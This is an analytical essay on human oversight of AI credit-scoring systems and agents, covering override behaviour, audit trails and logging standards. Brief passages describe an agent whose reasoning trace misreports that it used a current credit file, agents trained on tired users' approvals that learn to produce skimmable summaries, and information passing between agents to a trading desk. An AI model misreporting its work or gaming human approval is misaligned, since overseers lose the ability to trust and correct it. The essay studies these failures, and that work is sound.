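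Blind obedience doesn't explain this, because when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They followed the system too little to earn more than people without AI, though most would have earned more by following it every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as an aversion to algorithms. So a bank can't infer from a high override rate that its officers are correcting unfair recommendations.

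The experiment differs from lending in several ways. It used an adding task instead of a real job, the stakes were only a few euros, and participants chose the better of two applicants instead of reviewing a refusal. They were also paid for good predictions, not fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it for the money. But a bank that judges its loan officers by how many of their borrowers default gives them much the same incentive.

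### How the employer's aims enter through the override

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that the incentive matters. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They saw themselves as representing its perspective, and none expressed any willingness to challenge its guidelines. They mostly wanted to do what their company wanted, whereas Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to want to reduce the risk.

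In the loan case, an officer judged by defaults has good reason to override a doubtful acceptance but little reason to override a doubtful refusal, because an applicant who gets no loan can't default. Even if she is honest, careful and well trained, her overrides would still shift results in the bank's favour. The bank's risk team can look for this by counting overrides of acceptances and refusals separately for each group of customers. An officer's average may look respectable even if she corrects 60% of wrongful acceptances but only 10% of wrongful refusals, which are the errors that hurt applicants.

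There is also evidence that people are less likely to question a harsh judgement when they think it came from an AI system rather than a person. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades at similar rates, but teachers corrected overly harsh ones less often when they thought the AI had given them, which widened the gap in fairness between the two kinds of error by 22%.

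One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, thinks people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. If that is true of lending, officers will be slowest to correct wrongful refusals. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, and a bank might well choose people like them to oversee its system.

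### Making people think before they accept

Several remedies change what the officer sees, or when she sees it. The best-known are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried three: making people decide before they saw the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an ordinary explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and mainly those who enjoy demanding thought benefited.

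Deciding before they see an AI's answer doesn't stop people from changing their minds for the worse. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI system's answer. In 203 cases, the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and people gave up the right answer in 94 of them, or 46%. When the AI was right, they corrected a similar share of their wrong answers (200 of 481, or 42%).

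Each person then saw the advice again with one of six kinds of support. Accuracy rose significantly for those who saw how confident the AI was, but not for those who had to state their own confidence or answer questions about the AI's suggestion. With 18 people per group, the study could have missed a real benefit, and the paper contradicts itself on whether written or visual explanations helped.

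The main drawback is time. An officer who must decide first has to assess every application without the system's help, which removes most of the reason for buying it. The bank could compromise by hiding the recommendation on a random tenth of files until she has entered her own decision. This would also keep her in practice and let the bank measure how accurate she is on her own.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, would remove the recommendation. In his proposal, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the person. For the man who asked for €12,000, the screen might list an €8,000 debt from last winter's credit file under "refuse" and a steady income under "accept". When Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this, participants made more accurate decisions than those given recommendations. They also relied less on the system,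 although they slightly underused it when it was right.

This suits the officer because she can check a dated piece of evidence more readily than a verdict. But she has to read both lists for every file, even the many where the system's recommendation would have been right. If the system predicts repayment better than she does, leaving her to weigh the evidence could make lending decisions worse.

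### Showing where the system is weak

Displaying the system's uncertainty adds little time, but the results depend on the task. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, some people saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. On visual puzzles, they corrected 37.5% of its errors, more than any other group, though the differences could be due to chance. On law-school questions, they corrected 35.0% of its errors but accepted only 55.0% of its right answers. Their overall accuracy on these questions was 47.0%, slightly below the 48.5% achieved by people who saw only the AI's answer.

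Probabilities may be more useful for deciding which cases need a person at all. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that used the AI's top answer when its probability was far enough above the runner-up's, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. The calculation used existing answers, so the rule still needs testing with new people. In a bank, a similar rule would give the officer fewer files and more time for each.

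It would not have helped this applicant. The system may rate someone with an €8,000 debt and a short time in his job as a bad risk with high confidence. Its probability depends on the data it received and does not account for the possibility that the credit file wrongly lists a debt as unpaid. To catch his case, the bank would also have to route files by the age of their data.

People can also learn in advance where a system tends to fail. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report that such explanations helped people who had to keep adjusting a changing process. Reviewing loan files is different work, but the idea transfers easily. A loan officer who reads "The system has no data on repayments made after the date of the credit file" knows what to check, which she wouldn't learn from "The system is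 95% accurate". The provider could put such warnings in the instructions for use that Article 13 requires, though they can cover only weaknesses that someone has already found.

### Feedback, training and planted errors

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback on decisions may be what makes explanations useful.

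Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to document, but there is little evidence that it works. Warning people that AI systems make mistakes can lead them to adopt fewer of a system's errors, but they can still make more mistakes than people who work without AI. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Monash Business School reports that her team is developing a course for teachers on this basis. The course will need its own trial.

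Another option is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A bank could mix closed files with known mistakes into the officer's work. The officer would get immediate feedback and see errors more often, and the bank could measure what share of the planted errors she catches.

The last effect has a drawback. In the earlier example, the officer has d′ = 2 and the system is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose the bank adds 53 planted errors to every 1,000 real files, so that about 6% of what she sees is wrong, and she adjusts her threshold to that rate.

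| Per 1,000 real files | No planted errors | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors corrected, out of 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0.5 | 8.7 |

She corrects about 2.6 more real errors but wrongly overrides about 8.2 more correct recommendations. Planting errors is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful override. That may be true of wrongful refusals, and the bank could limit the damage by having a colleague review each override. The planted errors also take 80 minutes of her time per 1,000 real files, at ninety seconds per file. Officers may resent what feels like a trap, so the bank should probably tell them about the planted errors and not punish them for the results.

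### Workload, authority and penalties

All these remedies require time, which the officer's manager controls. At 90 seconds per file, she can review 300 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. Suppose she has doubts about 15 of them and phones each applicant for six minutes. The calls take 90 minutes, in which she could have reviewed 60 files. If her quota is 300, she can meet it only by skipping the calls or rushing the other files. A bank that sets such a quota therefore determines how much oversight it gets, regardless of its written policy on human review.

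Penalties for overriding have a similar effect. An officer who cares equally about both kinds of mistake should override when she thinks that a recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But suppose her manager reproaches her for each override that turns out badly, while wrongful refusals rarely come to anyone's attention. If a bad override costs her k times as much as a missed error, she does best to override only when the probability of an error exceeds

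k / (k + 1)

With k = 9, she must be 90% sure. Even a neutral rule can raise k. If every override requires a ten-minute report, each disagreement with the system takes as long as nearly seven files, while agreement takes one click. The bank could make the effort more equal by asking for a one-line reason in both cases, or for reasons on a random sample of confirmations.

Overseers need the authority to act on a doubt before they are certain. If the only choices are "confirm" and "override", an officer who suspects that a credit file is out of date but can't prove it will probably confirm. A third option that puts the application on hold and requests a new file would let her act on the suspicion, provided held applications don't count against her quota. Without such powers, she may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors she had no real chance to prevent.

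Overseers also need work they can tolerate. Faas and colleagues warn that oversight can turn experts into monitors whose work is monotonous, stressful and remote from what they trained for. In their workshops, some participants liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to occur in those tests. The researchers recommend designing oversight around what makes other jobs satisfying, such as variety, use of one's skills, some control over the work, contact with colleagues and a manageable workload. The recommendation is sensible, but they based it on workshops and theories of work, and have yet to show that more satisfied overseers catch more errors.

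### A year of ordinary work

Experiments on advice and how it is presented typically last less than an hour and include far more errors than a good system would make. The two colonoscopy studies followed working professionals for months, but they measured how well doctors find polyps, not how well they correct a system's mistakes. We can't tell from this evidence how many errors a loan officer would catch after a year of using a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

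A study that follows loan officers for a year could measure how often they catch the system's mistakes, without planting any errors. Credit bureaus eventually correct their records, so researchers could compare the file the system used with the corrected version and identify recommended refusals that were based on a debt already repaid. They would then check whether the officer had confirmed or overridden each one, and the bank would reopen the wrongful refusals. Researchers would also need to check a random sample of overrides against original documents, to count how many correct recommendations the officers had wrongly overridden.

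The researchers could assign officers at random to four groups. The first would work as usual. On a tenth of files, the second would decide before seeing the recommendation. The third would learn each morning which of the previous day's debts no longer existed. The fourth would have no quota and no extra paperwork for overrides. Every three months, every officer would also assess a set of closed files without AI.

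To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 50% in the share of errors corrected, the study would need about 390 wrong recommendations per group if all decisions were independent. Because some officers are consistently better than others, 27 officers per group with 50 wrong recommendations each is more realistic. If 1% of recommendations are based on a debt that has already been repaid, an officer will see 50 in 5,000 files, or about 17 working days. The researchers could therefore measure each group several times during the year to see whether its performance declines.

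The tests without AI would help to explain any decline in the errors officers correct. If officers in the ordinary group correct fewer errors by the end of the year but assess closed files as well as before, they have kept their skill but stopped using it. More practice would then do little for them, and the bank should look at their workload and incentives. If their results without AI have also fallen, Bainbridge's irony applies to lending, and the officers who decided first on a tenth of files should have lost less skill than the others.

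## What an audit trail must record

Premise 6 is that if the officer confirms the wrong refusal, an auditor can discover the mistake later from the records. Suppose the bank's log has one line about the applicant: "12 June, 09:14:48, application 5512, refusal confirmed". The line is true, but the auditor can't tell from it how much debt the system attributed to him or where it got the figure.

### Logs, provenance records and documentation

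A typical log entry has a time, the component or person it came from, a code for the kind of event, and the data itself, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI logging.

A provenance record shows where a result came from. It links the man's score to a particular model and credit file, and the model to the past loans that the software firm trained it on. PROV is a common vocabulary for linking data, activities and the people or organisations responsible for them. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that PROV has no category for why someone acted.

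Documentation describes the system in general, including its purpose, tests and instructions for use. The software firm wrote most of it before the man applied, so it can't show what happened to him. An audit trail combines enough of all three kinds of record for an outsider to reconstruct and check one decision.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from explaining the model. They argue that outsiders can check a system against a standard even if the system is neither transparent nor explainable. For example, a bank's auditor can prove that a credit file was out of date without understanding the model's weights.

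The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued in 2021 that traceability should cover how and why people created a system as well as its mechanical operation, so that others can connect its behaviour to someone who can answer for it. In the loan case, Kroll's standard means the audit trail should let the auditor find out whether anyone decided how old a credit file the system could use, and who was responsible for deciding.

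### One record for one refusal

The table lists the fields that a full record of the man's refusal might contain and, for each one, a question the auditor could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Time of recommendation | 12 June, 09:14:07 | Had he already repaid the debt by then? |
| Input | Debt of €8,000, plus the other 299 inputs | How much did the system think he owed? |
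| Source of input | Credit bureau file dated 20 January, fetched on 12 June | Did the bureau send old data, or did the bank reuse an old copy? |
| Model and configuration | Model 4.2; refuse above a score of 70; no limit on the age of files | Did a recent change to the software or its settings cause the refusal? |
| Output | Refuse, with a risk score of 80 | Did the system recommend refusal, or did the officer overrule an acceptance? |
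| Explanation shown | "Existing debt; short time in present job" | Did the screen give the officer the real reasons? |
| What the officer saw | Summary page for 41 seconds; credit file not opened | Could she have noticed the date of the file? |
| Officer's action and reason | Confirmed at 09:14:48; no reason given | Who made the final decision, and on what grounds? |

The trail needs both the date of the source file and the date the bank fetched it. Together they help an auditor trace old data to the bureau, if the bank fetched a January file in June, or to the bank's own storage, if it fetched the file in January. If the bank recorded only the fetch date, the auditor would see "12 June" and think the data were fresh.

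The bank has to store the explanation as it appeared, because it may not be able to produce the same one again. The reasons can change with the reference group or the version of the explanation software, even when the model stays the same. The bank should also store the screen layout, because if the date was at the bottom of a long page, the officer may have had the page open without seeing it.

The 41 seconds don't prove that she read the page. The reason field has a similar weakness, because an officer who must fill it in 300 times a day will soon find a phrase that fits every case.

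If the software firm holds the first six entries and the bank the last two, both logs need the same application number. They also need synchronised clocks, or the officer may appear to have confirmed the recommendation before the system made it.

### A standard record for every decision

Solozobov calls this scattering of evidence the Fragmented Trace Problem. Model software logs predictions, rule engines log the rules they applied, and monitoring tools log server health, but they are not required to describe a decision in the same record. He proposes the Decision Event Schema, a format with one structured record per decision. Its six groups of fields cover the inputs, the model or rules, the other systems involved, quality indicators, human overrides, and time and integrity data.

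The "freshness" field, which gives the age of the oldest input, would have exposed the error at once. But the schema has three levels of detail, and the lowest requires only ten fields, none of which is an input. Solozobov thinks this level satisfies the AI Act's basic duty to record events automatically, though he advises using at least the middle level for every decision by a high-risk system. If he is right about the duty, a bank could meet it with a record that contains no facts about the applicant.

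The lighter levels exist for systems that make thousands of decisions a second, which full records would slow down. Lending is much slower. If 200 officers each review 300 files a day and a full record takes 20 kilobytes, the top of Solozobov's range, the bank stores 1.2 gigabytes a day. It needs to write just over two records a second, and Solozobov's lowest estimate of how fast full records can be written is three a second. He extrapolated these speeds from other systems and has not yet measured them, but the bank has enough spare capacity that it can hardly claim full records are technically too difficult.

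The schema also treats overriding and confirming differently. If the officer overrides the system, the record must contain her role or identifier, her reason, the time, and both outputs. If she confirms a refusal, "no override" is enough when the bank classes the refusal as the model's decision, but the schema requires a name and a reason when the bank classes it as a human decision. Classing it as a human decision is more work but better, because the wrongful refusals that matter most to applicants are ones that an officer confirmed. The schema has no field for the explanation on the screen, although a bank could add one.

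Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found that only his own covers all the layers he identified, which is unsurprising because he designed it to cover them. The comparison usefully lists what other formats leave out, but nobody has yet shown that auditors reconstruct decisions better with his format.

For neural networks, the schema can record inputs and outputs, but not how the model got from one to the other. Solozobov's companion paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), adds that the records alone can't show whether a person's intervention was substantive or ceremonial.

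### From a log to a legal finding

A complete and accurate log can still be useless as evidence. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers yes-or-no questions of fact that a court or regulator might have to settle, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment or whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains both a typing, which assigns the recorded events to legal categories, and the relation on which the answer depends, such as which data came from which source or who had authority at a given moment.

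The log shows that the officer confirmed the refusal at 09:14:48, but not whether she was able to intervene. The entry would look the same if the bank had switched off the override button that morning, or if her role didn't allow her to overrule a score of 80. The record must also show whether she had authority to override at that moment, and how long she had before the refusal took effect. In Janssen's terms, a log without these facts may fulfil the duty to record events, but it can't serve as evidence that oversight was possible.

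The relation between steps matters most when each step was allowed. In one of his examples, an AI agent reads confidential documents about a company deal, and another agent in the same firm sends a message to the trading desk. Both agents had permission. The firm broke the rules only if information from the documents reached the message, and even accurate log entries for the two actions can't establish that.

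Part of this is true by definition, because nobody can derive an answer from a record that doesn't determine it. The requirement for typing is more debatable, since an experienced auditor who sees "8000, bureau file" will know without a label that this is personal data about a debt. Janssen allows for "functionally equivalent" forms, and admits that the criterion may be trivial if the records companies already keep contain what it requires. He also limits it to facts about particular events, so it doesn't cover whether a system is fair or explainable. Even a record that meets the criterion may be false or incomplete.

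### Standards still in draft

Two standards should eventually turn the AI Act's logging duty into detailed requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for formal comment.

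The European project has also narrowed. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), listed Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, but it now covers only logging. In March 2026, ISS (2026) listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, but the September draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has only human oversight in its title. Developing the parts separately may be faster, but it increases the risk that the logs will lack what overseers or their auditors need.

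The draft of Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow two weeks later. Both dates miss the end-of-2026 target for the standards and would leave providers about six months before the duties for loan systems apply.

The draft of Part 1 defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is narrower than an applicant might hope. The loan system passes both checks even though it used an old file.

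The same draft's definition of an "event" is more helpful because it includes an expected change that doesn't occur, which would cover a credit file that should have been updated and wasn't. Whether the system must log such an event depends on the provider's analysis of what could go wrong, so the log will contain the failure only if somebody foresaw it. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft states that developers and others can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

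VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the ISO/IEC draft requires an audit trail to record. Most of these items concern technical errors, including error codes, failed operations and recovery attempts. An outdated credit file may produce none of these, because the software is still working as designed.

### What a hash chain can show

A bank that receives a complaint has a motive to tidy up its records. A hash chain makes later changes visible. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short string called a hash, in such a way that nobody can in practice find different data with the same hash. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

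h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the man's is number 500. If someone changes the date of his credit file, h(500) changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who has the original h(1000) can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Deleting the entry has the same effect.

However, the auditor must have obtained h(1000) from outside the bank's control, because whoever runs the computer can change entry 500, recalculate all the later hashes and present a chain that looks intact. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and says that it doesn't protect against someone with full control of the machine. One remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside body every evening. The bank could then rewrite without detection only the entries made since the last hash was sent.

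With this simple chain, proving that the man's entry is genuine means showing the auditor the 500 entries that follow it, which are other people's loan files. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check his entry without seeing those files. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left at the top. To connect one entry to the top, the auditor needs one hash from each level. With 10,000 entries there are 14 levels, and 14 hashes of 32 bytes make 448 bytes, which is the size Zhang measured.

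Neither structure reveals an event that was never logged, because the hashes link only the entries that exist. If the system recorded a debt of €8,000 that the man did not owe, the chain protects that figure from alteration just as it would a correct one. To find missing or false entries, the auditor has to compare the log with independent records, such as the number of refusal letters the bank posted or the man's own bank statement.

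### The Horizon case

The British Post Office showed what can happen when nobody makes that comparison. From 1999, its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people on charges such as theft and false accounting, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them.

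The law made the records hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster had to produce such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it.

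In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In one incident in 2015, a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the branch appear to be missing £24,000.

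A hash chain would have preserved the records of those four deliveries unchanged. Fujitsu's archive used checksums, which serve a similar purpose, and its staff cited them in witness statements as a reason to trust the data. But the checksums could show only that a file hadn't changed since it entered the archive, not that the cash had ever existed.

Better records alone would not have prevented the convictions. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and an archive of detailed transaction data, but in many cases prosecutors never requested the archived data. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

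Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, so its errors, like the outdated credit file, had definite right answers. The case suggests that the bank's audit trail should also include known faults, the complaints that revealed them, and a record of everyone who could change the data, including the software firm's engineers. It also suggests treating a log entry such as "Debt of €8,000" as good evidence of what the system read on 12 June, but very weak evidence that the man owed that amount.

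### Replaying a recommendation

An auditor with a full record could rerun the system to check whether the log matches what the system does, then set the debt to zero to see whether the recommendation changes. Solozobov warns that a successful replay does not prove the decision was sound, because records that are enough to reproduce an output may not show whether the system had the right data.

A points table or a typical credit-scoring model should give the same score whenever the inputs and version are the same. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, for three reasons.

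The first is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely words. At zero, it always picks the most probable one.

The second is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can affect the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

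In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. When they rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Without such a fix, the recommendation on a borderline application could depend on how busy the server was.

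The third is that the prompt the user typed may be only part of what the model received. The provider may have changed its hidden instructions, the documents that the system looked up, or the model itself under an unchanged name. To replay a run exactly, the bank would need

- the complete text that reached the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents;
- the exact model weights;
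- the temperature and the seed, the number that starts the random draws;
- the same software and hardware, with calculations that don't depend on other users' requests.

A bank that rents a model over the internet can't store its weights, and the owner may withdraw the version it uses within a year or two. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system built around another company's model. They found that the firm building such a system is responsible for its compliance but depends on the model's owner for much of the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The software firm in the loan case would have the same problem, and could ask for a contract that guarantees access to old versions for as long as customers can complain.

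If an exact replay is impossible, the auditor can run the stored prompt many times on the same version. If 70 of 100 runs recommend refusal, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. This would show that an identical applicant had a fair chance of a different recommendation, which the man might reasonably want to know. The auditor would still need the stored output to see what happened on 12 June.

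### Records about applicants and staff

A fuller record gives the bank more information about people who may never become its customers. EU data protection law requires the bank to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for an applicant who discovers a mistake in month seven, though financial law may require a bank to keep them longer. The draft of prEN 18229-1 ties retention to the harm, so if the harm is irreversible, the bank must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is sensible, but the bank has to keep everyone's records because nobody can tell in advance which few people will need them.

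Solozobov proposes storing hashes of personal data instead of the data. An auditor who obtains the original credit file from the bureau could then check that it is the one the system read. But if the bureau has since corrected the file and kept no old copy, the auditor has nothing to compare with the hash. A plain hash also gives little privacy. For example, a whole-euro debt between zero and €100,000 has only 100,001 possible values, so anyone with a laptop could hash them all in under a second and find the match. Combining the data with a long number before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

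Encryption is better suited to the loan record. The bank could encrypt the man's data, put the encrypted version in the hash chain and keep the key elsewhere. The auditor can read the data while the key exists. The bank destroys the key when the retention period ends or the man has a valid claim to erasure. Nobody can read the entry after that, but the chain remains intact.

The audit trail also records the officer's screen time, the files she opened and the time of each click. An auditor could use this data to help judge whether her oversight was real, but her manager could use it to push her to work faster. If she knows that the bank is timing her, she may leave files open while she does something else, which would make the data less reliable as evidence but still intrusive.

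The record can also protect the officer. If the credit file failed to load, the log is her best defence against the accusation that she never looked at it. A reasonable compromise would let auditors see an individual officer's timings only when they investigate a particular decision, and show managers only team averages. By default, the schema replaces the officer's name with a code, which helps a little, but in a branch with three officers everybody will know whose code it is.

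### Finding out how much to record

Janssen has designed an experiment that would test part of this. Three panels of experts would answer the same factual questions about the same cases. The first panel would get a plain log, the second the log with a provenance record, and the third a record with both relations and legal categories. He would count correct answers and answers of "cannot determine", and measure the time taken. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, his criterion would be false or trivial. He has not yet reported results.

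For the loan record, researchers could build closed cases with a known history and give some auditors the full record, others the record without the source dates, and others the record without the officer's screen. The researchers should count wrong answers separately from admissions that the record is insufficient, because an auditor who confidently blames the wrong person does more damage than one who gives up. Some cases should contain a false entry or omit an event, to test whether auditors trust a tidy record too much. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in correct answers would take about 80 independent answers per group, and perhaps twice as many if each auditor answers several questions.

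Test cases that researchers invent cover only the failures they thought of. A bank could also draw 50 real refusals at random every quarter and have an outside auditor reconstruct them from the stored records, then check the results against the original documents. If all 50 reconstructions are correct, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. If one is wrong, the bank learns which field was missing.

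To measure the burden on staff, the bank could show managers the individual timings for a random selection of teams and let only auditors see the rest. If officers whose managers see the timings keep files open longer than other officers but correct no more errors, they are spending the extra time to look careful. The bank should then stop showing managers the timings and rely less on them as evidence that anyone checked a file.

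## Overseeing and investigating AI agents

The record of one loan recommendation fits into a table with eight rows. Suppose the bank replaces its loan system with an AI agent that handles each application from start to finish. The agent requests the credit file, reads the man's bank statements, emails him about a missing payslip, compares his case with the lending rules and writes a recommendation for the officer. At step 14 the credit bureau's server doesn't respond, so the agent uses a copy of the file the bank saved in January. At step 300 it recommends refusal. The officer could have stepped in at any point, and the auditor has to search 300 steps for the mistake.

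### What a trace contains

A trace is the record of an agent's run, in order. It usually contains four kinds of entry:

- messages, such as the bank's instructions, the officer's replies and anything other agents send;
- reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts;
- tool calls, the agent's requests to other software, such as "fetch the credit file for application 5512";
- results, which are whatever that software returns.

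In the man's case, the result at step 14 is "no response, saved copy of 20 January returned", but the reasoning text at step 15 is "I have the credit file and can now check his debts". An auditor who reads only the reasoning will miss the mistake. Tool calls and results are usually better evidence than reasoning text, which can leave out what determined an action.

Reading the whole trace isn't practical either. If its 300 steps average 200 words each, the officer would have to read 60,000 words for one application, which would take more than four hours at 240 words a minute.

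Agents' records can be incomplete as well as long. Solozobov's record format has six groups of fields, and he assessed how many of them different kinds of system could fill. A system that follows written rules can fill five completely, but a network of agents can't fill any. Agents divide a decision into small parts, so no single step is the decision. Each agent or outside service keeps its own records, sometimes in another company, so the evidence is scattered. When one agent delegates a task to another, it can also be unclear who is responsible for the result. Solozobov's analysis was theoretical and used his own format as the standard. The bank's single agent, with its whole trace in one place, would presumably do better than a network.

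### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more experience working with agents than people in most other professions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work.

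Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, for example by listing files it must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. Developers then planned the task with the agent and divided it into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned not to go "completely hands-off" after an agent made a technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one.

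They rarely watched the agent work. When they did, they skimmed, or relied on rough signs of trouble such as an unusually long run. One found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when corrected, and so stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

Developers did most of their oversight after the agent had finished, by reviewing its code. They found the code harder to check because they hadn't written it, and each time the agent fixed something, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. One developer approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To cope with the volume, the developers used four shortcuts, each of which could fail in the loan case.

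| Shortcut | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did | The plan says "fetch the current credit file", but the agent opened an old one |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the work is correct | The test checks that a credit file is present, not how old it is |
| Skim the output and summaries for anything odd | A debt of €8,000 looks normal |
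| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The officer doesn't know how the bureau's server handles errors |

One participant gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. This is a reasonable way to catch a mistake by one agent, but two agents that read the same January file will both get the debt wrong.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can read. They are probably right that nobody will read everything, but interviews can't show how many mistakes each shortcut lets through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which makes it easier to skip watching and review only the result. An officer whose agent takes 300 steps on its own doesn't have that advantage, and she probably knows less about software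 than professional developers do.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Many agents ask permission before they act, which is meant to keep the user in control. The user must then judge whether each action is safe, what it might lead to and how it fits the agent's plan, all while trying to finish a task. The agent produces information faster than she can absorb it, and most requests are harmless. After enough of them she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. Her skills may also fade from lack of practice.

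They add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so an agent trained on her approvals may learn to write more such summaries, even if no developer intends it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

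Frequent approval requests leave the officer little time to consider each one. If the bank's agent asks for approval 20 times per application and she handles 30 applications a day, she gets 600 requests, which take 50 minutes at five seconds each. If the agent asked only before the two actions that matter most, such as sending a letter or entering a recommendation, she could spend 50 seconds on each request in the same total time. However, the agent would then not ask at step 14, because opening a saved file looks harmless. Asking less often therefore requires someone to decide in advance which steps are dangerous.

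Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- *The effects are modest and people will adapt*, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence of harm comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and the evidence that professionals lose skills is mixed.
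- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but point out that no screen can make up for a session that is too long or a user who lacks the expertise. This is their most convincing reply, since an officer with a quota of 300 files would gain little from a better trace.
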